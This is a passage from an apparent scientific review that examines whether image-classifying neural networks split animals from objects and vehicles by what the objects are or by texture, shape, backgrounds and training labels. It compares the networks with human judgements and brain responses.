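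Units that preferred animals formed large regions of the grid, as did units that preferred objects. Maps built from an untrained AlexNet or from raw pixels had no such regions. Scenes alone therefore can't explain the split in AlexNet, at least if "scenes" means the backgrounds of the test pictures.

Backgrounds could still have shaped the grouping during training, as they did when networks learned to place lone polar bears near ice. *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, a conference abstract, reports that a network trained on cut-out objects categorised pictures about as well as one trained on full scenes, but failed to develop robust selectivity for faces, places or food. Animals weren't among the three categories. A network can evidently categorise objects well without forming some of the broad groupings that full scenes encourage.

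The other open question is whether the network uses object statistics, such as fur or metallic sheen, or object content.

### Matching shape and image statistics

Isolated animals and objects differ in colour, outline and texture. Verosky and Cheung (2024) removed several of these differences in an experiment reported in a conference abstract, *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*. They used greyscale pictures of animals and objects that were either round or elongated overall. Each category had 12 to 16 kinds of item, such as squirrel or dolphin, with 16 pictures of each kind. They controlled low-level properties with SHINE, a toolbox that can equalise brightness and spatial frequencies across pictures. Animals and objects with the same overall shape therefore had comparable image statistics.

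Two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other with CLIP, sorted the pictures into animals and objects with 92–98% accuracy. A classifier that uses only roundness will be right half the time if both categories contain the same mix of round and elongated pictures. Overall elongation therefore cannot explain the result, and neither can colour. Average brightness and the amplitude spectrum are also unlikely explanations.

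Across the layers, grouping by shape appeared first and grouping by category appeared towards the end. Animals resembled one another from early layers onwards, but objects did so only in late layers. The early similarity among animals probably comes from simple visual features they share, such as curved contours. The late grouping of objects fits Alsallakh and colleagues' failure to find a neuron that separated all devices from other classes.

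Pictures matched on whole-image statistics still differ in many local details. A squirrel and a teapot can have the same outline proportions and spectrum, but only the squirrel has eyes and fur. Vision researchers call such features mid-level because they are more complex than a single edge but simpler than a whole object. The matched pictures rule out cruder object statistics as the cause of the split, but mid-level features remain a possible cause.

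Accuracy fell to between 53% and 80% when Verosky and Cheung kept only high or only low spatial frequencies, and the representations followed overall shape throughout the network. The networks' grouping by category was therefore much less robust than the first result suggests. It is unclear from the abstract whether the researchers fitted the animal–object classifier to these pictures or carried it over from ordinary photographs. Success with a carried-over classifier would be stronger evidence of abstraction.

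### Texforms

A more direct way to test mid-level features is to keep them while making the object unrecognisable. Texforms are distorted pictures that preserve an object's texture and coarse form but not the clear contours people need to name it. To make one, a program measures texture statistics in many overlapping regions of the original picture and adjusts a new image until its statistics match in every region. The regions come from a model of peripheral vision and grow with distance from a simulated point of gaze, which researchers place outside the picture.

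Pictures made with this model keep some structural information as well as texture, and *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) calls the belief that they keep none a common misconception. A texform of a cow would have cow-like texture roughly where the body was, whereas phase scrambling would spread the cow's wave patterns over the whole picture.

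Long, Störmer and Alvarez (*Mid-level perceptual features contain early cues to animacy*, 2017) tested whether animals and manufactured objects differ in mid-level features. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (*Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, 2023) note that people can sort texforms into animals and objects without being able to identify them. Long, Yu and Konkle (*Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, 2018) found that texforms also elicited the large-scale organisation by animacy in the ventral stream, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects.

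Doshi and Konkle ran the same kind of test on AlexNet, using 120 greyscale images, half of animals and half of objects, and a texform of each. For each unit in their map, they measured the preference for animals over objects, once with the original images and once with the texforms. The two patterns of preference correlated at 0.93. They conclude that the large-scale division doesn't require highly abstract features and can arise from visual statistics, especially coarsely localised texture.

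This is the best evidence so far that object statistics can produce most of the pattern, but the correlation says nothing about its strength. Let $p_i$ be unit $i$'s preference with originals and $q_i$ its preference with texforms. If

$$q_i = 0.2\,p_i$$

for every unit, the correlation is exactly 1 even though the difference between animals and objects has shrunk by 80%. Each preference is also an average over 60 animals and 60 objects, so many individual texforms could lie on the wrong side. The percentage of texforms that fall on the same side as their originals would be a more useful figure.

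A network that responds to texforms may still use more than mid-level features when it is shown an intact cow. Texture could be enough on its own, while a recognisable outline adds further evidence. To find out, researchers need pictures that keep the outline and change the texture.

### The texture dispute

Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The networks were also much worse than people at recognizing silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks trained on photographs might fail on drawings only because drawings are unfamiliar, so Geirhos and colleagues didn't rely on those results alone.

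As in the background tests, a wrong label can still belong to the right broad category, and a cat with elephant skin is an animal whichever cue the network follows. Suppose a test combines the shapes and textures of five animals and five vehicles in every possible conflicting pair. Of the 90 combinations, 40 take both cues from the same group. A network that always chose the texture would be wrong about the shape every time, yet right about its broad category in

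$$\frac{40}{90}\approx 44\%$$

of the pictures. Only the other 50 pictures, such as a truck covered in fur, would show whether shape or texture determines the network's choice between animal and vehicle.

The network also represents more about shape than its label shows. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes classifiers trained on the inner layers of networks whose weights stayed fixed. A classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 identified the texture of these conflicting pictures 80.9% of the time and the shape 66.2%. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers closer to the output. A network could therefore separate animals from vehicles partly by shape in its inner layers and still label them mostly by texture.

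A network's training pictures affect how much it needs the arrangement of an object's parts. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks whose final units could respond to patches between 11 and 227 pixels wide. Larger patches improved accuracy on colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, but helped much more on textureless sketches of 125 kinds of object.

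Farahat and colleagues then added a second network that combined the local features from across the picture. To test whether the arrangement of these features mattered, they shuffled them before passing them to the second network, because shuffling the picture itself would also have cut through the parts. The second network improved accuracy only slightly for the animal photographs, but a lot for sketches when the first network had small patches. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks can learn fairly long-range spatial relations, up to an intermediate scale rather than the full global shape, and that they use different strategies for different ImageNet classes.

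Networks can thus identify animals in photographs largely from small local features, which fits the idea that fur and eyes produce the animal side of the split. However, a small patch can also contain grass, so this part of the study doesn't separate the animal from its surroundings. The sketches do separate them, and they show that networks can learn to use arrangement when texture is missing, though not that a network trained on photographs has learned to do so.

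### Photographs, drawings and sketches

*The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020) tested VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, on 42 objects. Each object appeared as a photograph cropped from its background, a line drawing of exactly the same view, and a simplified sketch with somewhat distorted parts. VGG-16 recognised the photographs well but did poorly on the drawings and sketches. The 480 online participants were close to perfect on photographs and drawings and only slightly worse on sketches.

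The three versions were more alike in VGG-16's inner layers than in the labels it gave them. Singer and colleagues compared the versions layer by layer with RSA. Photographs and drawings had a surprisingly similar structure up to the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, which summarise nearby responses. After that, the correlation dropped sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same pattern but was weaker throughout. Drawings and sketches, however, became more alike up to the second-to-last layer, perhaps because the later layers responded strongly to the missing texture.

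A network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with textures altered so that they no longer help identify the object, did better on drawings but not on sketches. Its late layers also represented photographs and drawings more similarly. Singer and colleagues then took the original network, kept everything up to the fourth pooling layer fixed, and retrained the rest on drawings. The retrained network still had difficulty with sketches, but it was about as accurate on drawings as on photographs, so the earlier layers had already learned features general enough for drawings.

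These results give some support to the idea that the animal–vehicle split reflects the objects themselves, but they don't establish that the split persists in drawings. The drawings kept the exact outlines of the photographed objects, which could produce much of the similarity in the intermediate layers. The study also compared all pairs of objects rather than testing animals against vehicles, so finer similarities could match even if the broad split were absent. The split could also remain even if many individual labels were wrong.

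Matching matrices wouldn't guarantee that the drawings fall on the correct sides either. Suppose that turning a photograph into a drawing shifts every representation by the same amount $c$:

$$r_{\text{drawing}} = r_{\text{photo}} + c.$$

The straight-line distances between drawings then equal those between photographs, and RSA finds a perfect match. If $w$ is the direction that separates animals from vehicles, however, the score of each drawing is

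$$w\cdot r_{\text{drawing}} = w\cdot r_{\text{photo}} + w\cdot c.$$

A large value of $w\cdot c$ would put all the drawings, including those of trucks, on one side of the boundary. A researcher should therefore check whether drawings fall on the correct side of the original boundary and whether drawn animals still score higher than drawn vehicles. If only the second is true, the network still distinguishes the categories, but the change of style has shifted their scores relative to the boundary.

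### Mugs shaped like cows

Drawings change how an object looks without changing what it is, whereas a cow-shaped mug is an object with some of the appearance of an animal. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used nine sets of three pictures, and each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and a version of the object that looked like the animal. One set had a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another had a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring.

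The researchers compared two hypotheses. Under the category model, lookalikes belong with ordinary objects, and under the appearance model they belong with animals. The design makes the two models almost independent. Among the 351 pairs of pictures, both models predict similarity for the 108 pairs within one of the three groups and dissimilarity for the 81 pairs of an animal with an ordinary object. They disagree about the other 162 pairs, which include one lookalike and one picture from another group. The correlation between the models is therefore

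$$\frac{81\times108-81\times81}{162\times189}\approx0.07.$$

The table gives each model's correlation with the similarities that people judged and with those in the last layer of two networks.

| | Category model | Appearance model |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

The networks grouped mugs that look like cows with other mugs, while human visual cortex represented them as more like cows. If the networks' split depended only on eyes, legs and similar animal parts, the networks should have represented these lookalikes as more like animals. They didn't, so at least in the last layer, something about the objects outweighed those parts.

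The networks may group a cow-shaped mug with other objects because they have learned what mugs are, or simply because of its handle and glossy surface. Bracci and colleagues note that an ordinary mug and a cow mug share shape and texture as well as function. Even in the raw pixels, lookalikes (objects made to resemble animals) were more similar to their matching ordinary objects than to other objects, but they were not more similar to their matching animals than to other animals. The networks also grouped images more by category than by appearance in every layer, including early layers that can hardly recognise a mug. However, activity in early visual cortex fitted neither the category grouping nor the appearance grouping, so simple visual features probably don't explain the networks' whole grouping.

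Training on object labels is another explanation. ImageNet has a class for coffee mugs, and training teaches a network to give mugs that label whatever their decoration. Bracci and colleagues suggest that this training may explain why the networks identify cow mugs so well. The last layer holds the class scores, so a cow mug and an ordinary mug can be close there because both score highly for "coffee mug", even if the network has no general category of artefacts.

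Class scores can also be used to separate animals from inanimate objects. Thorat and colleagues, in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (2019), trained a classifier on the last layer of VGG-16 to separate 480 pictures of animals or their parts from 480 pictures of inanimate objects or their parts. It classified 92.2% of held-out pictures correctly. As with the summed animal scores in Jérémie and Perrinet's study, this doesn't require a single feature for all animals.

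In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested the role of training directly by retraining the last two layers of AlexNet with lookalikes labelled either as animals or as objects. They then measured how well each network fitted the two models on 99 pictures left out of the retraining, a third of them lookalikes. They also tested networks with other kinds of training. The table below shows the correlations.

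| Network | Lookalikes with objects | Lookalikes with animals |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet trained on Ecoset, with more everyday categories | 0.56 | 0.09 |
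| AlexNet with added feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Retraining two layers was enough to reverse the grouping, so the fixed earlier layers contained information that could support either grouping. The labels determined which information the last layers used. This weakens the case that the original grouping reflects an abstraction the network formed independently of its labels.

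The fourth row is the closest to a test of abstraction. The network learned to separate ordinary animals from ordinary objects, then grouped lookalikes it hadn't been trained on with the objects. Texture alone probably doesn't explain this, because the network trained on Stylized ImageNet did the same. But the lookalikes may also share backgrounds with ordinary objects. A butterfly-shaped rattle, for example, is more likely to appear against the white background of a product page than on a flower. Most of the training photographs came from a general image collection or a web search, and the description of the stimuli doesn't mention removing backgrounds.

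The correlations for the retrained networks also contain less information than those for the others. These networks have only two output scores per picture, and if the two scores differ for each picture, the correlation between any two pictures is always 1 or −1. Their matrices therefore show only whether the network gives the same label the higher score for both pictures. The layer before the output showed similar trends, with smaller effects.

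CLIP placed lookalikes about equally far from animals and objects. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, a sensible answer that a choice between "animal" and "object" doesn't allow. Duyck and colleagues found that its captions mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of the nine original lookalikes. Captions often describe both, while an ImageNet label names only one thing, so training on captions may have made CLIP more likely to represent the two together.

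### One picture with two interpretations

Every design so far leaves some visual difference between the animals and the objects. Boger and Firestone came closer to removing it in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* by using visual anagrams, which look like one thing and then another when rotated. They chose six pairs from several thousand candidates made by an image generator. Three of these pair an animal with a vehicle: a duck with an aeroplane, a sheep with a car, and a horse with a boat.

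Boger and Firestone tested only people, not image models. In one experiment, participants found a target 108 milliseconds faster when it differed in animacy from the surrounding pictures than when it didn't. Both conditions used the same pictures in different orientations. In later experiments, featureless silhouettes and written names didn't produce this advantage. Reviewers of an earlier version of the paper cautioned that some mid-level cues from the arrangement of parts might remain.

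The same pictures would make a useful test for networks. Rotation leaves the average colour and the amounts of light and dark unchanged. Turning a picture upside down also preserves its amplitude spectrum exactly, while a quarter turn swaps the horizontal and vertical patterns. But a network's filters are sensitive to orientation, so a detector for an upright horse's legs may stop responding when the picture is rotated. Anagrams therefore control for simple object statistics better than for mid-level features.

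A researcher could take the direction that separates animals from vehicles in ordinary photographs and apply it to the horse–boat picture in both orientations. If the picture fell on the animal side when oriented as a horse and on the vehicle side when oriented as a boat, its colour and brightness couldn't be responsible. If it stayed on one side, the researcher would need to check that the network recognised both the horse and the boat before drawing a conclusion, because rotating ordinary photographs caused large drops in accuracy in Alsallakh and colleagues' tests.

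## Comparison with human judgements and brain responses

Most people would group a horse with a frog rather than with a truck, although horses and frogs look different and live in different places. If a model's animal–vehicle split reflects what objects are, the model should agree with people about which objects are similar on broad distinctions like this one. A model that sorted pictures by texture or greenery would also agree with people on many pictures, but it would be expected to group a truck in a wood with the animals. Researchers have compared models with people's judgements and with recordings from the visual cortex, whose higher areas respond in clearly different ways to animate and inanimate things.

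### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. If the pictures show a horse, a frog and a truck, picking the truck implies that the horse and the frog are the most similar pair. The task needs no category names or rating scale, so people can judge by meaning, appearance or both.

The largest collection of these choices uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people, with one photograph for each kind of object. The responses cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects. To fill the gaps, researchers give each object a short list of numbers, chosen so that the lists together predict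 people's choices as well as possible.

A network can take the same test. If pictures $i$ and $j$ have representations $x_i$ and $x_j$, their similarity is $S_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$. The two pictures with the highest similarity form the pair, and the third is the odd one out. The similarities can also give a probability for each pair:

$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

If the similarities were 2 for horse and frog, 1 for horse and truck, and 0.5 for frog and truck, the truck would be the odd one out with probability 63%. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People often disagree, so even an ideal model could match only about 67% of the THINGS choices.

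Most of these choices depend on how broad categories relate to one another. THINGS objects fall into 27 categories, such as animals, food and furniture. If the categories were equal in size, 89% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories. A typical question is therefore whether a truck is more like a chair or a horse, and a model could get many such questions wrong while still separating animals from vehicles.

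### Agreement at three levels of abstraction

In a 2024 preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues report collecting a second set of choices, called Levels, from 473 people to find out where models and people disagree. Coarse triplets contained pictures from broadly different categories, and fine triplets contained pictures from the same category. Class-boundary triplets tested whether people and models could pick out the picture from a different class.

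The table shows how often models chose the same picture as the majority of people, before and after the researchers trained them to agree with human judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplets | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
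| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The lowest coarse score, 36.1%, came from a vision transformer trained as a classifier and is barely better than guessing. Classifiers did very well on class boundaries, since they are trained to distinguish classes. After the extra training, all the models beat the human figure on coarse triplets. This is possible because the human figure is for individuals, whereas a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 100%.

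Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture similarities between close relatives, such as two dog breeds, much better than more abstract similarities, such as that between a dog and a fish. In one classifier, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, which the researchers attribute to shared texture, colour or background. We would expect this kind of mistake if the animal–vehicle split reflected only the scenes objects appear in, although texture and colour could also come from the lizard itself. After the extra training, lizards lay closer to other animals.

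*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already found that ImageNet models make many errors even on triplets where people should agree strongly. Models trained on much larger collections, including pictures with captions, made almost no errors on these triplets. The errors therefore depend partly on training data, and a result for one ImageNet classifier may not apply to newer models. But larger training sets didn't remove the problem on the coarse Levels triplets, where the best model scored only 57.4% before the extra training.

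The way Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected the models suggests that some of the missing structure was present but had too little weight. They began with a large pretrained model, the teacher, and fitted a transformation

$$x' = Wx+b$$

to make its similarities predict the THINGS choices. The transformation can stretch some directions in the representation and shrink others, but it can't add information about a picture. The transformed teacher matched 61.7% of held-out choices, not far below the 67% limit, so much of what people use must already have been in its representation. A low odd-one-out score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about broad categories.

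The researchers then used the teacher to group ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters, generated 10 million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and trained other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. After this training, the models were also more uncertain about triplets that people took longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before this training and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterward.

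Better agreement with people doesn't guarantee that the models now rely more on objects. The THINGS photographs include surroundings, and the fitted $W$ will stretch any direction that helps predict people's choices. If the horse stands in a field and the frog sits among leaves, a direction for greenery could help as much as a direction for animals.

BREEDS is a more demanding group of tests, in which a classifier learns broad classes from some kinds of object and then has to recognise other kinds in the same classes. This resembles fitting an animal–vehicle direction without frogs and ships and then checking where they fall. The extra training improved performance on all four BREEDS tests. The improvement is some evidence for a broader category, but unfamiliar kinds of animal may still appear in familiar surroundings.

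### What the dimensions contain

An odd-one-out score doesn't identify which properties a model and people share. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* makes a similar criticism of comparisons between models, which mostly show whether representations overlap, not what the overlapping part represents.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify those properties. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, using 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. They then fitted one small set of dimensions to these choices and another to the human choices. Every picture has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores are close to zero, so researchers can try to name what the highest-scoring pictures share. The method produced 70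 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 and four other networks had larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions. The difference was smaller but still present for CLIP, even though it had learned from captions. Only five human dimensions and six VGG-16 dimensions were unclear, too few to account for the contrast.

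This supports the view that networks rely more on appearance than people do, but the visual–semantic distinction doesn't separate objects from backgrounds. In VGG-16, for example, the semantic property "home-related" could describe a sofa or the living room around it, and the visual property "green" could describe a lettuce or a lawn.

The dimension for animals is more informative. Mahner and colleagues looked for pictures that scored high on the human version and low on the network's, or the reverse. The human dimension gave high scores to animals that the network's dimension barely responded to. The network's dimension also responded strongly to natural objects, cages and mesh. Cages often surround photographed animals, so the network may have learned to treat them as evidence of an animal. The repeated pattern of wires could also resemble scales or feathers. In either case, the dimension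 isn't purely about animals. However, the researchers chose the pictures with the largest disagreements, so we can't tell from them how often the network makes this mistake.

Mahner and colleagues also edited the colours, shapes and backgrounds of example pictures to see which dimensions changed. For the background edit, they used a picture of a manhole. Repeating the test with pictures of caged animals, uncaged animals and empty cages would show how much the animal dimension depends on the animal and how much on the cage.

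People and networks can also make the same choice for different reasons. For 10 million triplets, the researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much the choice probabilities changed. In a sizeable fraction, people and VGG-16 agreed on the odd one out, but different dimensions influenced their choices most. Agreement that the truck is the odd one out therefore doesn't show that the network grouped the other two because they are animals.

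### Training on a few broad classes

Training a network on a thousand separate labels doesn't reward it for representing horses and frogs as similar, so it may give broad categories less weight than people do. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, tested the effect of broad labels by training networks from scratch on the same ImageNet pictures with between 2 and 64 classes. They changed only the labels and the size of the last layer. This experiment comes closest to directly testing high-level structure against simple image statistics.

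The broad labels came from a second network that had already finished training, such as AlexNet or CLIP. Mehta and Bonner found the principal axes of its representation, the directions in which the pictures vary most. If $v_j$ is the $j$th axis and $\mu$ the average representation, a picture with representation $x$ gets the score

$$z_j=(x-\mu)\cdot v_j.$$

Each axis splits the pictures at the median score, so one axis gives two classes, two give four, and three give eight. For CLIP, the first axis separated natural objects from artefacts, and the second separated large cats from fruit on branches. The new network received only the class numbers, not the scores or any of the older network's weights.

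For comparison, Mehta and Bonner made classes in the same way from raw pixels. They reduced each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, used its 12,288 colour values as the representation, and split the pictures along the principal axes of those values. If any broad division of the pictures were enough to produce human-like representations, these classes should have produced them too.

The researchers used RSA to compare the trained networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes, and with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at pictures of objects. In higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on eight classes derived from AlexNet or CLIP matched networks trained on 1,000 classes. "Matched" means that the two confidence intervals overlapped, which doesn't prove that the scores were equal. When the researchers instead predicted each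 small region's response from a weighted sum of network features, the networks needed 32 classes to match 1,000-class training on the human data.

Networks trained on pixel-derived classes aligned much less closely with the cortex. In early visual areas, they scored below even an untrained network. But alignment in those areas depended little on training, and the untrained network was the best match for the first visual area in macaques. The results from higher areas are therefore more relevant to the animal–vehicle split.

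Broad labels helped more with human judgements than with brain responses. In a comparison covering 380 kinds of object from THINGS, a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes produced object similarities that correlated with people's at 0.576, against 0.392 for a network trained on 1,000 classes. The eight-class network was closer to people's judgements for 82% of all 1,854 objects. It also matched people's judgements better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on just two classes derived from AlexNet or CLIP gave a clear improvement, and the gains levelled off after about eight classes.

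Animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups in maps of both the eight-class network and people's judgements. The groups were less distinct in ordinary ImageNet networks. The coarse structure people use is evidently easy for a network to learn, and 1,000-class training doesn't emphasise it. In another experiment, networks trained with broad labels on 10,000 pictures agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

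Part of the eight-class network's advantage may come from its training, which pushes pictures into a few tight groups. The human similarity matrix also has strong blocks for animals, food and other broad categories. A 1,000-class network may contain the same distinctions but give more weight to differences within each block. Mehta and Bonner tested a simple version of this idea by keeping only the main axes of each network's representation. With three or more axes, the eight-class network still matched human judgements more closely, so it wasn't just a compressed copy of the 1,000-class network.

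Labels based on human categories also worked, but needed more classes. Mehta and Bonner replaced each ImageNet class with one of its ancestors in WordNet. Networks trained with 10 or more of these broader classes matched human judgements better than networks trained with the original 1,000, and those trained with 57 also matched higher human visual cortex better. Versions with two to four classes may have done worse because WordNet first divides physical entities from abstractions, which puts nearly every photographed object on the same side. The benefit of using fewer classes doesn't depend on copying the axes of a trained network. However, neighbouring WordNet classes can share surroundings as well as meaning.

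### What the pixel control rules out

The pixel control shows that dividing pictures by their largest differences in brightness, colour and rough layout doesn't produce brain-like representations, but it doesn't test all the pixel statistics that could separate animals from vehicles. The best linear rule in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment got about 75% right because they fitted it to the two categories. A principal axis follows whatever varies most among all the pictures, which may be mainly brightness, so a white dog and a white van could easily fall on the same side.

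The pixel-derived task may also have been too simple. A network can measure brightness without learning to detect fur, wheels or grass, so it is unlikely to develop the features found in higher visual cortex. Labels based on detailed texture or the layout of edges would be a stronger test of the idea that image statistics are enough.

The successful labels may still have come from recognising scenes. AlexNet's first axis separated colourful natural scenes from colourless manufactured objects, which mixes surroundings, colour and kind of object. CLIP's second axis had fruit on branches at one end, and the branches could matter as much as the fruit. The new networks might have learned to recognise places from these labels. The pixel control doesn't rule this out, because its labels didn't require recognising anything.

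Alignment scores are unlikely to reveal whether a network separates animals from vehicles by the objects themselves or by their surroundings. Suppose 90% of animals appear in natural surroundings and 90% of vehicles in built ones. Labels based only on surroundings would then agree with labels based only on objects for 90% of the pictures. A network trained on either set of labels could therefore come close to people's judgements of ordinary photographs.

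The THINGS comparison also averages each network's activity over all of the roughly 14 pictures of each object. This reduces the influence of an unusual background, such as a car park behind a horse, but not of a typical one. If most of the horses stand in fields, the network's average activity for horses will still contain information about fields.

Mehta and Bonner also labelled the ImageNet classes as natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A large language model drafted the labels, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand. Together the three distinctions give eight classes, but the indoor–outdoor distinction refers directly to surroundings, so good agreement with people after training on all three couldn't be credited to the objects alone. Each label also applied to a whole ImageNet class, so a picture of a horse indoors still counted as outdoor. A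 network could therefore learn the indoor–outdoor distinction from the objects themselves, so training on it doesn't isolate the use of scenes either.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could derive one set of labels from cut-out objects and another from the same photographs with the objects removed and the holes filled. They could then train networks on the full photographs with each set of labels and compare the networks with people. Test pictures on which the two sets of labels disagree would be the most informative.

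### People see the background too

The more general objection is that agreement with people can't show whether the split reflects objects or scenes, because people also use context. They know that cows live in fields and cars belong on roads, and in most comparisons they judge photographs that show both the object and its setting. Brain recordings have the same problem. In Mehta and Bonner's study, people viewed photographs of natural scenes while being scanned, so the cortex was responding to the surroundings as well as the objects. A network could match those responses partly by representing places. Dujmović and colleagues showed with their single-pixel networks that a good RSA score doesn't identify which cue a network uses.

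*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found that the dimensions shared across networks encode low-level image statistics as well as semantic properties. Networks and people might therefore agree because natural photographs lead many visual systems to develop similar features, which need not be about objects.

Mahner and colleagues' 2024 preprint includes a partial test of whether people use the background in the odd-one-out task. One group of 276 people judged 300 THINGS triplets with instructions to focus on the object, and another group of 346 judged the same triplets with instructions to focus on the whole image. Agreement between the two groups was 0.872, practically the same as the 0.874 within the object group, so the instruction made no measurable difference. People may have concentrated on the objects in both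 conditions, or the backgrounds may have influenced both groups equally. The backgrounds may also have suggested the same answers as the objects, in which case the choices couldn't show which one people used.

People use context, but they still separate animals from other things when the scene can't help. Bracci and colleagues found that human visual cortex kept isolated animals apart from the scenes where they live, and Boger and Firestone found an effect of animacy with the same picture in different orientations. People can therefore be a good comparison for image models if the pictures don't let context reveal what the object is. The THINGS choices and the human brain scans are weaker comparisons because they use ordinary photographs.

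The odd-one-out task could separate the effects of object and scene with a triplet such as a horse on grass, a cow on a road and a truck on a road. Someone judging by object would pick the truck, and someone judging by scene would pick the horse. Picking the cow would fit neither. Repeating the test with many animals, vehicles and backgrounds would measure how often people and models use each cue. If people chose by object 90% of the time and a model did so only 50% of the time, the model would rely less on objects than people do, even if the two agreed almost perfectly on horses in fields and trucks on roads.
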